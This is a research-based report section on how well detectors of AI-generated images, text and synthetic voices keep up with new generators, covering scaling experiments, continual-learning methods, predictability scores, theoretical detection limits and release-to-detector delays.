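*Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), by Ant Group's GuangJian team, describes a single detector for AI-generated images, manipulated faces, edited photographs and forged documents. When the team added about 14 million ScaleDF images to its 2.3 million existing face samples, the AUC on public deepfake benchmarks fell by 4.9% relative to the original model.

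The power law does not predict a fall. Images beyond ten million should have neither helped nor hurt, and the new ones came from about a hundred methods. The team suggests that the new data may have differed too much from the benchmarks, contained too many near-duplicates, or upset the balance of the training set, where ScaleDF made up about 86% of the face data after the addition. The paper reports only one such experiment and did not test these explanations separately, so the result shows that adding data can hurt performance but does not identify why.

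The team had more success with a balanced mixture. In a series of training runs, adding edited photographs improved detection of edited photographs and AI-generated images but worsened it for faces and documents. When the team then added documents and AI-generated images, detection of each improved by about 6%, and the other gains largely remained. The final training set had 12.5 million samples, with roughly similar amounts of the four kinds.

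The researchers attribute these effects to how the fakes were made. In one comparison, they added AI-generated images and forged documents to a training set of edited photographs. Average performance on photo-editing benchmarks fell by 1.6%, but it rose by 9% to 20% on the three benchmarks whose edits resemble a generator's output. Training helped little with fakes made by an unrelated technique. A version of the detector trained only on AI-generated images classified 92.9% of such images correctly, but only 28.3% of items in the face-manipulation test. Adding a new image generator to the training data may therefore do nothing to help a bank detect swapped faces.

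Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, raise a different doubt, about whether including a particular generator in the training data matters at all. They retrained existing detectors on images from 19 generators, then tested them on other images from five of those generators and on images from generators left out of training. To keep the comparison fair, they scored every generator's images against the same pool of real images.

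| Test set | Mean AUC on generators in the training data | Mean AUC on held-out generators |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0.864 | 0.870 |
| Test | 0.865 | 0.853 |

Overall, the detectors did no better on generators they had trained on than on held-out ones. One held-out model, Playground v2.5, was among the easiest to detect.

This seems to contradict Epstein and colleagues, whose detector caught at least 96% of a generator's images once it had trained on them. Two things may explain the difference. Gushchin and colleagues average over detectors whose AUC on the test set ranges from 75.8 (FreqNet) to 98.5 (DMID), and a detector that has learned little from any generator will not show a benefit from training on a particular one. More importantly, many of the held-out generators had relatives in the training data. For example, Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 were held out, but the training data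 included Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1. A generator's own samples add little if the detector has already learned to recognize it from its relatives.

The detectors did worse on the hardest part of the collection, which contains mostly recent models. Their mean AUC was 0.754 on its seven open generators and 0.744 on its nine proprietary ones. Averages for individual generators ranged from 0.86 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large-Turbo to 0.64 for Kandinsky 5. Part of the drop is due to the team choosing images that closely matched real ones. No detector trained on Kandinsky 5, so the test does not show how much samples from it would have helped.

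Generators that share a component are also not always equally easy to detect. Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo, another difficult model, use the same autoencoder as the FLUX generators, one of which was in the training data. The detectors still did worse on these two than on FLUX.1-dev, which was also absent from the training data.

### Updating a detector without losing what it knows

An operator cannot easily retrain on every past generator each time a new one appears. Training only on the new images takes less computing, but the detector then tends to lose its ability to recognize older fakes, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They measure it as the drop in accuracy on each generator between the point when the detector has just learned it and the end of the training sequence. For example, a fall from 96% to 90% on BigGAN counts as six points of forgetting. Fleet limits the problem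 by retraining on some older images too.

In *EVOKNOW*, Peng, Jin and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, keep no fakes from earlier generators. They first train a general detector, EvoKnow, on one generator and freeze it. For each new generator, they add a small module, train it on ten of that generator's images and a set of authentic ones, and freeze it too. Later training therefore cannot overwrite earlier modules.

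EvoKnow then chooses which module judges an image. It converts the image into a list of numbers **z**, multiplies that list item by item with the list of weights **w**<sub>i</sub> for each module *i*, adds up the products, and uses the module with the highest total. The weights for a new module come from a direct calculation that needs only the new images and running totals from earlier ones. Choosing the wrong module is one way EvoKnow can still lose accuracy on older generators.

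In a sequence of 14 generators, from ProGAN to Stable Diffusion 3, EvoKnow lost an average of 4.3 points on earlier generators as it learned new ones. Ordinary training on one generator after another lost 23.0 points, and training on all the accumulated images lost 1.8. The results for the other two methods come from another team's tests under somewhat different conditions, so the comparison is approximate. An operator who can store every old image and retrain on all of them should still do so.

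Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, found two causes of forgetting. An updated detector may lose the features by which it recognized an older generator, or it may keep them while the boundary between real and fake shifts toward the latest generator. With Google's Imagen 3, for instance, the AUC stayed high as the detector learned later generators, but accuracy fell, and resetting the boundary recovered most of the loss. Epstein and colleagues saw the same calibration failure with GLIDE, but in *DECODE* the detector had trained on the generator, and its own updates caused the failure.

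DECODE treats the causes separately. During each update, a penalty discourages changes that overlap with those made for earlier generators. Afterward, the system recalculates the boundary from a small random sample of real and fake images that it has stored from every generator so far. If X holds the features of these images and Y their labels, the new weights are

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY.

DECODE uses ridge regression, which finds the weights that best predict the labels, with a penalty, λ, that keeps the weights from growing too large. The calculation takes one step. The system chooses λ by leaving out each image in turn and checking how well the rest of the sample predicts it. After learning eight generators in sequence, DECODE had an average accuracy of 99.4%, and its accuracy on earlier generators had fallen by 0.4 points. On 11 generators it had never seen, its accuracy was 95.4%.

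These methods make additional samples easier to use, but some generators still help more than others, as the results for EvoKnow show. Peng and colleagues trained the general detector on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then gave it ten images from each of seven other generators.

| Generator | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 78.1% | 96.2% | +18.1 |
| Midjourney | 93.1% | 96.1% | +3.0 |
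| VQDM | 95.7% | 97.4% | +1.7 |
| GLIDE | 95.5% | 96.3% | +0.8 |
| BigGAN | 93.8% | 93.8% | 0.0 |
| Wukong | 99.7% | 98.6% | −1.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 99.7% | 98.5% | −1.2 |

About 85% of the total improvement comes from ADM, a diffusion model that, unlike Stable Diffusion, works directly on pixels. The detector had already trained on the version of Stable Diffusion before 1.5, and its accuracy on 1.5 fell slightly when samples from 1.5 were added. The pattern matters more than the scores because all seven generators are several years old.

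### Which releases are worth most to detectors

A developer who publishes a generator with a new architecture is likely to help detectors more than one who publishes another variant of Stable Diffusion. The argument that release aids detection is weakest for adaptations of models that are already public, which are the most common kind of release. Each adaptation may add a little variety, but after the first thousand or so, another one adds almost nothing.

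But architecture is only a rough guide. GLIDE also works directly on pixels, yet the general detector already classified its images well, and Kandinsky 5 was hard to detect despite sharing a component with FLUX. A developer can get a better answer by running several current detectors, at their usual cut-offs, on a few hundred of the new generator's images before release. If the detectors catch nearly all of them, further samples will add little. If they generally score the images above real ones but flag few, operators mainly need enough samples to reset their cut-offs. If they separate generated images from real ones poorly, the samples could be as valuable as ADM's were.

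The last result would also mean that current detectors miss many of the generator's fakes on the day of release. The developer would then have the strongest reason to give detector makers samples, and a good reason to do so before giving anyone else access to the generator.

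## Are text and voice detectors any better at keeping up?

Researchers can use a published text generator to detect generated text, a method that hardly works with images. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one), so anyone who has the weights can run a finished passage through the model and see how predictable each token was. Generators mostly pick words that a language model rates as likely, and people do so less often, so a very predictable passage probably came from a machine.

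Language models learn from much the same human writing, so one model can score text that another generated. If this works, a single published text generator could help defenders detect text from many others, including those whose makers publish nothing. The image detector AEROBLADE, by contrast, was little better than guessing on images from generators unrelated to the ones whose autoencoders it used.

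### Scoring how predictable a text is

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared a passage with slightly altered copies of itself. Their program blanks out two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone, has a second language model fill the gaps, and repeats this about 100 times. If a generator wrote the passage, most changes make it less probable, because the generator had already chosen words it rated highly. Changes to human writing can make it more or less probable. The score is

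log p(x) − average of log p(x̃),

where x is the passage, x̃ stands for the altered copies, and p is the probability under the suspected generator. On news articles by GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of this kind.

Mitchell and colleagues objected to trained classifiers because developers must train a new one for each new generator. Their own method, DetectGPT, avoids this, but its standard form needs probabilities from the suspected generator, and OpenAI did not provide these for ChatGPT.

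Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, found a cheaper test that also depends less on the suspect. They left the passage alone and compared each word with the alternatives that a model would have allowed in its place. The score is

(log p(x) − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability when a program draws every word at random from the model's predictions. Suppose that a model always offers three candidates, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Over 100 words, μ is about −80 and σ about 7. A text that uses the likeliest word 90 times and the second likeliest ten times has a log-probability of about −48, so it scores (−48 + 80)/7, or about 4.6. A text that uses the three candidates 70, 20 and 10 times scores zero. In the team's tests, generated passages typically scored around 3 and human ones close to 0.

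The team then scored text with older open models instead of the suspected generator. On text from GPT-2, OPT and GPT-NeoX, the mean AUC was 0.988 when each generator scored its own text and 0.960 when the substitutes did. On text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which only the substitutes could score, it was 0.934. Fast-DetectGPT caught 80% of ChatGPT's text at a false positive rate of 1%.

Predictability also depends on what the user asked for. A language model will find a paragraph about a capybara who studies astrophysics surprising, even if another language model wrote it on request. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, corrected for this with two closely related open models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct. Their detector, Binoculars, divides how surprising the text is to one model by how surprising the other model's predictions are to it:

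score = log-perplexity of the text / log-cross-perplexity of the two models.

Binoculars divides a text's log-perplexity, the average of −log p over its words, by its cross-perplexity. A text with a log-perplexity of 2.0 and a cross-perplexity of 2.5 scores 0.80. Another on the same subject, with the same cross-perplexity but a log-perplexity of 2.4, scores 0.96. Binoculars classifies texts that score below 0.901 as machine-written, including GPT-4's capybara paragraph, which scored 0.73. It caught over 90% of ChatGPT's text at a false positive rate of 0.01%, though it was not trained on any. It outperformed GPTZero, a commercial detector tuned to ChatGPT.

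This is the best evidence that publishing one generator helps to detect another, because the Falcon weights gave defenders a detector for a system whose own weights were secret. Defenders may not always need published weights. *Glimpse* (2024) adapts Fast-DetectGPT to closed models whose providers reveal only part of their predictions. If a service reports that the most likely words after "President" are "Joe" (37%), "Biden" (24%) and "Donald" (11%), the method estimates how the remaining 28% is spread over all other words.

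### Benchmarks from 2024 and 2025

In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested 12 detectors on text from 11 generators in eight kinds of writing, including recipes and news. They set each detector's cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts. The table shows the share of generated texts that five of the detectors caught. "Base" models continue a text, while "chat" models have had further training to answer requests.

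| Detector (false positive rate 5%) | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral, base | Mistral, chat | All 11 generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector (large) | 96.3% | 53.7% | 33.8% | 47.6% | 60.5% | 56.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 96.1% | 73.9% | 58.2% | 81.3% | 73.6% |
| Binoculars | 68.9% | 99.6% | 91.9% | 62.3% | 91.7% | 79.6% |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 38.8% | 99.4% | 97.1% | 28.9% | 95.6% | 66.5% |
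| Originality (commercial) | 99.1% | 98.2% | 89.9% | 71.0% | 95.5% | 85.0% |

OpenAI's detector, a classifier trained on GPT-2's output, was excellent on GPT-2 and poor on its successors. The two predictability methods transferred much better, even though the models they use to measure predictability were not among the 11 generators. Most detectors struggled with base models, which users can run and which lack the habits that chat training adds.

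The results also depended heavily on settings that users control. A *repetition penalty*, which makes a model less likely to reuse words, cut detection by up to 38 points. At a 5% false positive rate on news articles, Binoculars caught all of GPT-4's text when the model always chose the most likely word, but only 0.1% of the text from Mistral's base model with random sampling and the penalty. Only the open models in the test offered this penalty; commercial services have slightly different controls. The penalty comes from the paper on CTRL, a model that Salesforce released in 2019 partly in the hope of advancing detection.

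*EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) covers 29 versions of language models from seven families. Fast-DetectGPT's mean AUC fell from 0.91 on the Claude 3 Haiku of March 2024 to 0.65 on its successor that October, while RADAR, a trained classifier, lost only two points. Fast-DetectGPT's AUC also fell from 0.80 to 0.74 over successive versions of GPT-4o, but rose from 0.80 to 0.83 over three versions of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Newer models were often harder to detect, but the change varied widely between families.

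Yu and colleagues attribute the predictability methods' decline to a growing mismatch between the scoring model and the model that generated the text. Their experiment with Llama 2, an open model from Meta, supports this. Other developers had pruned Llama 2, removing parts of the network to make smaller versions. On text from these versions, Fast-DetectGPT had a mean AUC of 0.68 when the original Llama 2 did the scoring and 0.89 when a pruned model did. On text from fine-tuned versions, which developers had trained further, changing the scoring model made little difference. Publishing a variant can thus help defenders catch text from similar variants, but defenders need this help only because developers could download and prune Llama 2.

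For trained classifiers, the team recommends including the first version of each model family in the training data. This raised one classifier's AUC by about five points on later versions of GPT-4, but only about one point on later versions of GPT-4o.

Researchers still rely on both benchmarks, though they now contain few current models. *SPADE* (November 2026), a detection study, uses both but leaves out RAID's base models, on which detectors had done worst.

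### New models in 2026

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, ran the most informative test so far of how well detectors keep up. They took 4,000 abstracts published in the journal *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018 and had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, reduce each abstract to its main points and rewrite it from those points.

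Nakajima and Mizuno tested Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars as published, and also trained their own classifiers. Each classifier learned from 3,164 human abstracts and one rewrite of each abstract. They set every cut-off to flag 1% of human abstracts kept out of training.

| Generator | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | Classifier trained on the same company's earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.2% | 30.3% | 99.2% |
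| Qwen3 | 17.9% | 14.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.3% | 0.8% | 85.5% |
| Muse-Glimmer | 1.0% | 0.5% | 3.8% |

Across all 23 models, the median detection rate was 4.3% for Fast-DetectGPT and 2.5% for Binoculars. Moving the cut-off would not have made either detector reliable, since their median AUCs were 0.65 and 0.67.

Methods based on predictability seem to fail on rewritten text regardless of the generator's age. The two methods also caught just 0.1% of the rewrites by GPT-4, the oldest model in the test. Binoculars had caught 92% of GPT-4's text in RAID, at the looser false positive rate of 5%, but there the models wrote from a title instead of reworking a finished human text. EvoBench shows the same difference. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.98 on GPT-4's stories but 0.49, no better than guessing, on social media posts that GPT-4 had paraphrased.

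Classifiers detected rewritten text well when they were trained on the generator or something like it. For each of the 23 models, a classifier trained on that model's own rewrites caught at least 97.4% of them. One trained only on the same company's earlier models still caught more than 85% in 18 of 20 cases. The two exceptions were the first GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, Meta's first open-weight model in its Muse family. The classifiers failed suddenly when a company changed something fundamental, rather than getting steadily worse over time.

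When a model was made mattered more for detection than which company made it. A classifier trained on OpenAI's GPT-4o of November 2024 caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, but one trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of those by GPT-5.4. In the other direction, classifiers trained on the three latest OpenAI models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

Vocabulary explains much of this pattern. For each pair of models, Nakajima and Mizuno measured how much the word frequencies differed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no words in common). Classifiers trained on one model's text did worse on the other's when the difference was greater (a rank correlation of −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from their predecessors. A defender therefore needs only a sample of a new model's rewrites to predict whether its release will break a detector.

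Training on samples of a model's rewrites also restores detection. After Nakajima and Mizuno trained a classifier on 3,164 of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, it caught 97.4% of the others. Training on just 396 rewrites was enough to catch 84.6% for Muse-Glimmer and 99.0% for GPT-5. The researchers ran Muse-Glimmer on their own machines and bought GPT-5's rewrites through OpenAI's paid service, and the classifier needed nothing else from either model.

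A journal, however, must screen for all 23 models at once. Running all 23 classifiers side by side caught nearly everything but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because each classifier made its own mistakes. A single classifier trained on all the models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, and training it on every available rewrite did not help. Nakajima and Mizuno got the best compromise by choosing one joint cut-off for the 23 classifiers, which wrongly flagged 1.1% of human abstracts but still missed 16% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

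Institutions can instead buy a detector such as Pangram. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram to screen one of its 2026 tracks and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the track, without review. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts (0.02%). It caught 93.5% of the abstracts GPT-5 rewrote but only 20% of Muse-Glimmer's. It missed 45% of rewrites in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences.

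Pangram's makers have evidently chosen to miss fakes rather than accuse innocent authors. In a million texts of which 10,000 came from Muse-Glimmer, it would catch about 2,000 and wrongly flag about 200, so around nine in ten flags would be right. If its false positive rate were 0.11%, the upper end of the uncertainty range, about two-thirds would be right. No image detector tested on posts from X came close to that, though abstracts are far more uniform than those posts. The company retired the tested version at the end of September 2026, and its successor may do better on Muse-Glimmer.

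### Will generated text become undetectable?

If generators keep getting better at imitating people, detection may fail in a way that publishing more material cannot fix. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) derives a limit on the performance of any detector from the *total variation distance* (TV) between machine and human text. TV is the largest difference, across all sets of texts, between the probability that a machine's text falls in the set and the probability that a person's does. It is 0 if machines and people produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

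The proof is short. At a given cut-off, a detector flags some set of texts. By definition, machine text falls into that set at most TV more often than human text does, so the true positive rate cannot exceed the false positive rate plus TV. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, x. The highest possible curve rises as x + TV until it reaches 1, then stays there. Its area is

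∫ (x + TV) dx from 0 to 1 − TV, plus TV = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would catch at most 21% of machine text.

The theorem is sound, but the pessimistic conclusion depends on the assumption that TV shrinks as models improve. Nobody can measure TV directly for real text because there are too many possible passages. Sadasivan and colleagues ran two indirect tests. They trained small networks of increasing size on artificial three-token sequences, and compared four sizes of GPT-2 with human text after sorting all tokens into five groups. In both tests, TV fell as model size increased.

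Mitchell and colleagues doubted that this holds for modern systems, since DetectGPT did well even on the largest public models. They suggested that training with human feedback may widen the gap between human and machine text, because it rewards a model for more than imitating human text. Consistent with this, RAID found that chat models were usually easier to detect than their base versions.

The inequality also gives a minimum distance between the two kinds of text. If a classifier catches 97.4% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites and wrongly flags 1% of human abstracts, TV must be at least about 0.96. Detectors that missed Muse-Glimmer were therefore far from the theoretical limit and failed because they had not been trained on its text. The guaranteed distance is smaller for light editing. When Nakajima and Mizuno asked the models only to improve an abstract's clarity and coherence, and trained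 classifiers on 396 examples, the median detection rate was 75.9% at a false positive rate of 1%. For the hardest model it was 36.6%, which guarantees a TV of only about 0.36.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that small differences add up when a detector judges many samples together, or longer ones. Suppose that 60% of a bot's posts and 40% of a person's posts have some feature, and that the posts do not otherwise differ. The TV for one post is 0.2, so the AUC is at most 0.68. If the detector looks at 25 posts from the same account and labels it a bot when most of them have the feature, it is right about 85% of the time for either kind of account. The TV for all 25 posts together is 0.69, which raises the ceiling on the AUC to 0.95.

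In general, the number of samples needed to reach an AUC of ε grows in proportion to

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − ε)),

so halving the distance between machine and human text quadruples the number. As long as the distance is not zero, enough samples will reveal the machine.

The reply works well for a social media account with hundreds of posts, but poorly for a teacher with one essay. It also assumes that all the samples have the same author and, in its simplest form, that they are independent. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the dispute, adds that paraphrasing can still make detection difficult. Both theorems describe the best possible detector, which compares the exact probabilities of a text under the machine and under human writers. Published weights make it possible to compute the machine probabilities, at least when the detector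 knows the prompt, but nobody has the human ones.

### Synthetic voices

Detectors of synthetic speech are mostly classifiers trained on samples. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, Huang, Mao and Qian trained such classifiers on fakes from 1 to 16 generators. Separately, they varied the number of real-speech collections used to make the fakes, from 1 to 8. They tested the classifiers on ten outside collections.

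They scored each classifier by its *equal error rate*, the error rate at the cut-off where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of authentic recordings it wrongly flags. An equal error rate of 5% means a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. They also measured each classifier's error rate at a fixed cut-off and took the harmonic mean of the two rates, 2ab/(a + b). For example, an equal error rate of 5% and a fixed-cut-off error rate of 20% combine to 8%.

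As with face deepfakes, the variety of training data mattered more than the amount. The combined error followed a power law, falling as the number of generators and the number of sources grew. The classifier trained on 16 generators did best overall with only 2,500 clips from each.

The two kinds of variety had different effects, though. More recording sources lowered the equal error rate, meaning the classifier separated real from fake better, but sometimes made it less accurate at the fixed cut-off. More generators improved accuracy at the fixed cut-off but affected separation less consistently. Huang and colleagues suggest that varied recordings help a classifier learn what authentic speech sounds like, while varied generators help it label fakes with confidence. If they are right, a newly published voice generator helps mainly with calibration, and defenders can improve separation by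 collecting more real speech.

Some classifiers that looked nearly perfect on familiar data did badly on other data. The table shows mean equal error rates over ten test collections, up to two of which overlap with the training data. It also shows equal error rates on one of the ten, In-the-Wild, which consists of recordings found online.

| Training data | Hours of audio | Mean equal error rate | In-the-Wild |
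|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, a standard benchmark | 25 | 12.06% | 7.50% |
| Two datasets pooled | 900 | 8.78% | 4.32% |
| Twelve datasets pooled | 6,400 | 3.29% | 1.21% |
| The twelve, with a limit on clips per source and generator | 800 | 2.69% | 1.24% |
| The twelve, with small groups sampled more often | 6,400 | 2.34% | 1.16% |

The classifier trained on ASVspoof 2019 had an equal error rate of 0.26% on that benchmark's test, so its users would have expected about one error in 400. Limiting the number of clips from each combination of source and generator removed seven-eighths of the audio but still improved the result.

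The team then assembled 12,000 hours of speech from 17 public datasets, added output from recent generators to fill gaps, and trained a larger model. Its equal error rate was 0.80% on In-the-Wild and 6.47% on FSW, a harder collection of speech from social media. If 1% of recordings were fake, about 56% of those it flagged would actually be fake at the first rate, and 13% at the second. An operator would do somewhat worse than either, because the equal error rate relies on a cut-off fitted to each collection, which nobody knows in advance.

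To test detection on current systems, Huang and colleagues bought 5,000 clips in English and Chinese from each of nine commercial voice services. The larger model detected 96.0% of them on average, including 99.9% of Microsoft's, 87.3% of Alibaba's Qwen3 clips and 86.3% of ElevenLabs'. An earlier detector with over twice as many parameters, trained on six times as much audio, detected 39.9% of the Qwen3 clips. The test contained only synthetic speech, so it could not measure false positives. The clips also came directly from the services, but a bank would receive them over a phone line, and background noise and transmission can severely weaken a detector.

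### Do published models help more here than with images?

Published weights once helped defenders more with text than they do with images, since two Falcon models were enough to detect text from a closed system that neither closely resembled. Defenders already have open models for scoring text, so another release helps only if it is closer to the generators that attackers use, as the pruned Llama models were. Predictability scores barely work on rewritten text, so defenders depend on classifiers there. Classifiers need samples to train on, which a paid service can supply as well as a downloaded model can.

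Samples from most new language models add little because existing classifiers already transfer to them, often even across companies. Samples from models like GPT-5 or Muse-Glimmer help much more. The same is true of images, where a pixel-based diffusion model helped more than another version of Stable Diffusion. Text has the advantage that a word count can identify such a release in advance.

Voice detectors transferred to closed commercial services better than most image detectors transfer to new generators. The reason may lie more in the training data than in speech itself. Huang and colleagues used 17 datasets and added recent generators, while many of the image detectors that failed on recent generators were trained on one or two old ones. Published voice generators contributed to the result through their variety, and the classifier gained little from more than about 2,500 clips of each.

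## How long after a generator is released do detectors arrive?

Developers can train a detector to recognize a new generator once they have samples of its output. The third premise requires the detector to arrive before attackers exploit the generator, and whether it does depends on how quickly somebody collects those samples and trains on them. There seems to be no register of when detectors arrived, but the dates can be pieced together for a few famous generators. Three delays matter: the time until someone shows that a detector works on the generator, the time until the public can use a detector, and the time until a benchmark includes the generator so that buyers can compare products on it.

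### Six generators

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. In May, according to OpenAI, it published a simple "detection baseline" and samples of the full model's output. It released the full model about six months later, on November 5 (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019), along with a better detector.

Defenders could start work on detectors for Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT only after each was publicly released. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion on August 22, 2022. By mid-October, Sha, Li and colleagues had posted *DE-FAKE*, which tests detectors on Stable Diffusion and three other text-to-image generators. A hobbyist had also put a free detector of AI art on Hugging Face by then, though how well it worked on Stable Diffusion is unclear. The first benchmark came in March 2023 with the DIRE detector.

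OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022, without publishing its weights. In early January, Edward Tian, a Princeton student, put the detector GPTZero online. On January 18, 2023, Guo, Zhang and colleagues posted *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, along with a collection of questions answered by both people and ChatGPT, and detectors trained on that collection.

The later cases are less clear-cut. According to OpenAI's case study for the Partnership on AI (2024), DALL-E 3 arrived in ChatGPT in September 2023, and OpenAI announced a classifier for DALL-E 3 images on October 19. Outsiders could not apply to use the classifier until May 2024. Quentin Bammey's *Synthbuster*, an academic benchmark, had included DALL-E 3 by November 2023.

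OpenAI released its Sora app, which runs on Sora 2, on September 30, 2025 (NPR, *Kiss reality goodbye*, 2025). A week later, Product Hunt's *Flag AI generated videos (Sora2, Veo3..)* (2025) advertised an app for spotting Sora 2 videos but gave no evidence of its accuracy. By November, Hive (2025), which sells detectors, had a bot on X that listed Sora 2 among the generators it could identify.

Published tests of detectors on Sora 2 took longer. In December, *RobustSora* (Wang, Liu and Sun, 2025) tested ten detectors on 6,500 videos, including some from Sora 2, and found that the detectors relied partly on the logos that commercial services stamp on their output. Erasing the logos cut accuracy by 11 to 14 points on Sora 2 videos, compared with 3 to 6 points for two generators with less prominent marks. A detector trained on the first samples from a new generator can therefore learn features,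 such as a logo, that have little to do with how the generator works.

In January 2026, Shiohara, Yamasaki and Golyanik reported in *ExposeAnyone* a detector that worked on Sora 2 videos of faces, on which earlier methods did poorly. They trained a model on 445 hours of ordinary video to predict a speaker's facial expressions from the sound of the voice, then adapted it to one person using authentic videos of that person. To check a new video, the program divides the adapted model's error in reconstructing the expressions by the error without the adaptation. A ratio above 1 suggests an impostor, because the model does worse after learning how that person's face usually moves.

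The developers trained this detector without fakes, so they could have built it before Sora 2 existed. They needed Sora 2's videos only to test it. The method protects people with plenty of authentic footage, such as politicians, but it can't assess a video of a fire or a crowd.

Google's image generator Nano Banana 2 had a detector before it was released, the reverse of the usual order. Google puts a hidden mark in the images its tools make, and it opened a checker for that mark to everyone on November 20, 2025, three months before releasing the generator in February 2026. Detectors that don't use the mark took longer. In August, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, tested existing detectors on images that Nano Banana 2 and GPT Image 2 had generated from scratch, rebuilt from a reference picture or edited in part. These detectors did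 worse than on older material, while the team's own detector, SAP-DSP, held up better.

| Generator | Released | First detector shown to work on it | First detector the public could use | First benchmark to include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 (small model); November 5, 2019 (full model) | May 2019 | May 2019 | May 2019 (OpenAI's samples) |
| Stable Diffusion | August 22, 2022 | October 2022 | October 2022 (accuracy unclear) | March 2023 |
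| ChatGPT | November 30, 2022 | January 18, 2023 | Early January 2023 | January 18, 2023 |
| DALL-E 3 | September 2023 | October 19, 2023 (OpenAI's own tests) | May 7, 2024 (by application) | November 2023 |
| Sora 2 | September 30, 2025 | January 2026 | October 7, 2025 (accuracy unknown) | December 2025 |
| Nano Banana 2 | February 2026 | August 2026 (without the hidden mark) | November 20, 2025 (for the hidden mark) | August 2026 |

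For each generator, someone showed a working detector within one to six months of release, with a median of a little over two months. Detectors for Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT both took about seven weeks, although only Stable Diffusion's weights were public. Two cases are too few to settle whether access to weights speeds up detection, but these agree with the experiments in which samples were enough for detection.

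Six generators are a small sample, and they understate the usual delay because all six were famous when they came out. A student who built a ChatGPT detector in January 2023 could expect wide attention, but an obscure voice cloner may not get a detector for years, if ever. Any of the six may also have had an earlier detector than the one listed, since vendors seldom say when they added a generator and papers appear weeks or months after the work. But the first detector is often poor, so a useful one may come later. PLM, one of the best image detectors in the 2026 tests, still caught almost none of DALL-E 3's images, more than two years after OpenAI announced a classifier for them.

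How much the delay matters also depends on how long a generator stays current. If a working detector takes three months to arrive and the maker replaces the generator after a year, defenders are behind for a quarter of the generator's life. If the maker replaces it after six months, they are behind for half. Benchmarks also become outdated, since, as Ding and colleagues point out, their scores reflect the generator versions that existed when the dataset was built.

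### When the maker supplies the detector

A generator's maker has unlimited samples before anyone else has any, and could bring the delay down to zero. OpenAI has tried three times.

OpenAI released the first detector at the same time as the full GPT-2. It reported that the detector caught about 95% of the model's text, and judged this too low for the detector to be used alone. Text from larger models was harder to classify, but detectors trained on it were more accurate and more robust, so the May samples from the then-unreleased models were the useful ones for training. OpenAI also acknowledged that publishing the detector would help people evade it.

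OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) introduced the next detector on January 31, 2023, two months after ChatGPT, but the tool performed poorly. On a set of difficult English texts, it caught 26% of those written by AI and wrongly flagged 9% of those written by people. At those rates, a teacher with 100 essays, half of them written by ChatGPT, could expect it to flag 13 AI-written essays and four or five student-written ones, so about one flag in four would be wrong. If only 1% of the texts were AI-written, about 97% of the flags would be wrong.

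OpenAI knew the classifier was weak. In the later case study, it said that other detectors were already circulating without clear explanations of their limits, and that it had hoped to put those limits in context. It warned users not to rely on the classifier for decisions, but found that people did anyway. It withdrew the classifier on July 20, 2023, 170 days after releasing it.

OpenAI was more careful with DALL-E 3, and the detector was much better. *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that the classifier caught about 98% of DALL-E 3's images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI. But it flagged only 5% to 10% of images from other generators. Suppose 10,000 images in a million are synthetic. If all of them came from DALL-E 3, the classifier would catch about 9,800 and wrongly flag at most 4,950 authentic images, so at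 least about two-thirds of its flags would be right. If they all came from other generators, it would catch 500 to 1,000, and with 4,950 false alarms, more than four in five flags would be wrong.

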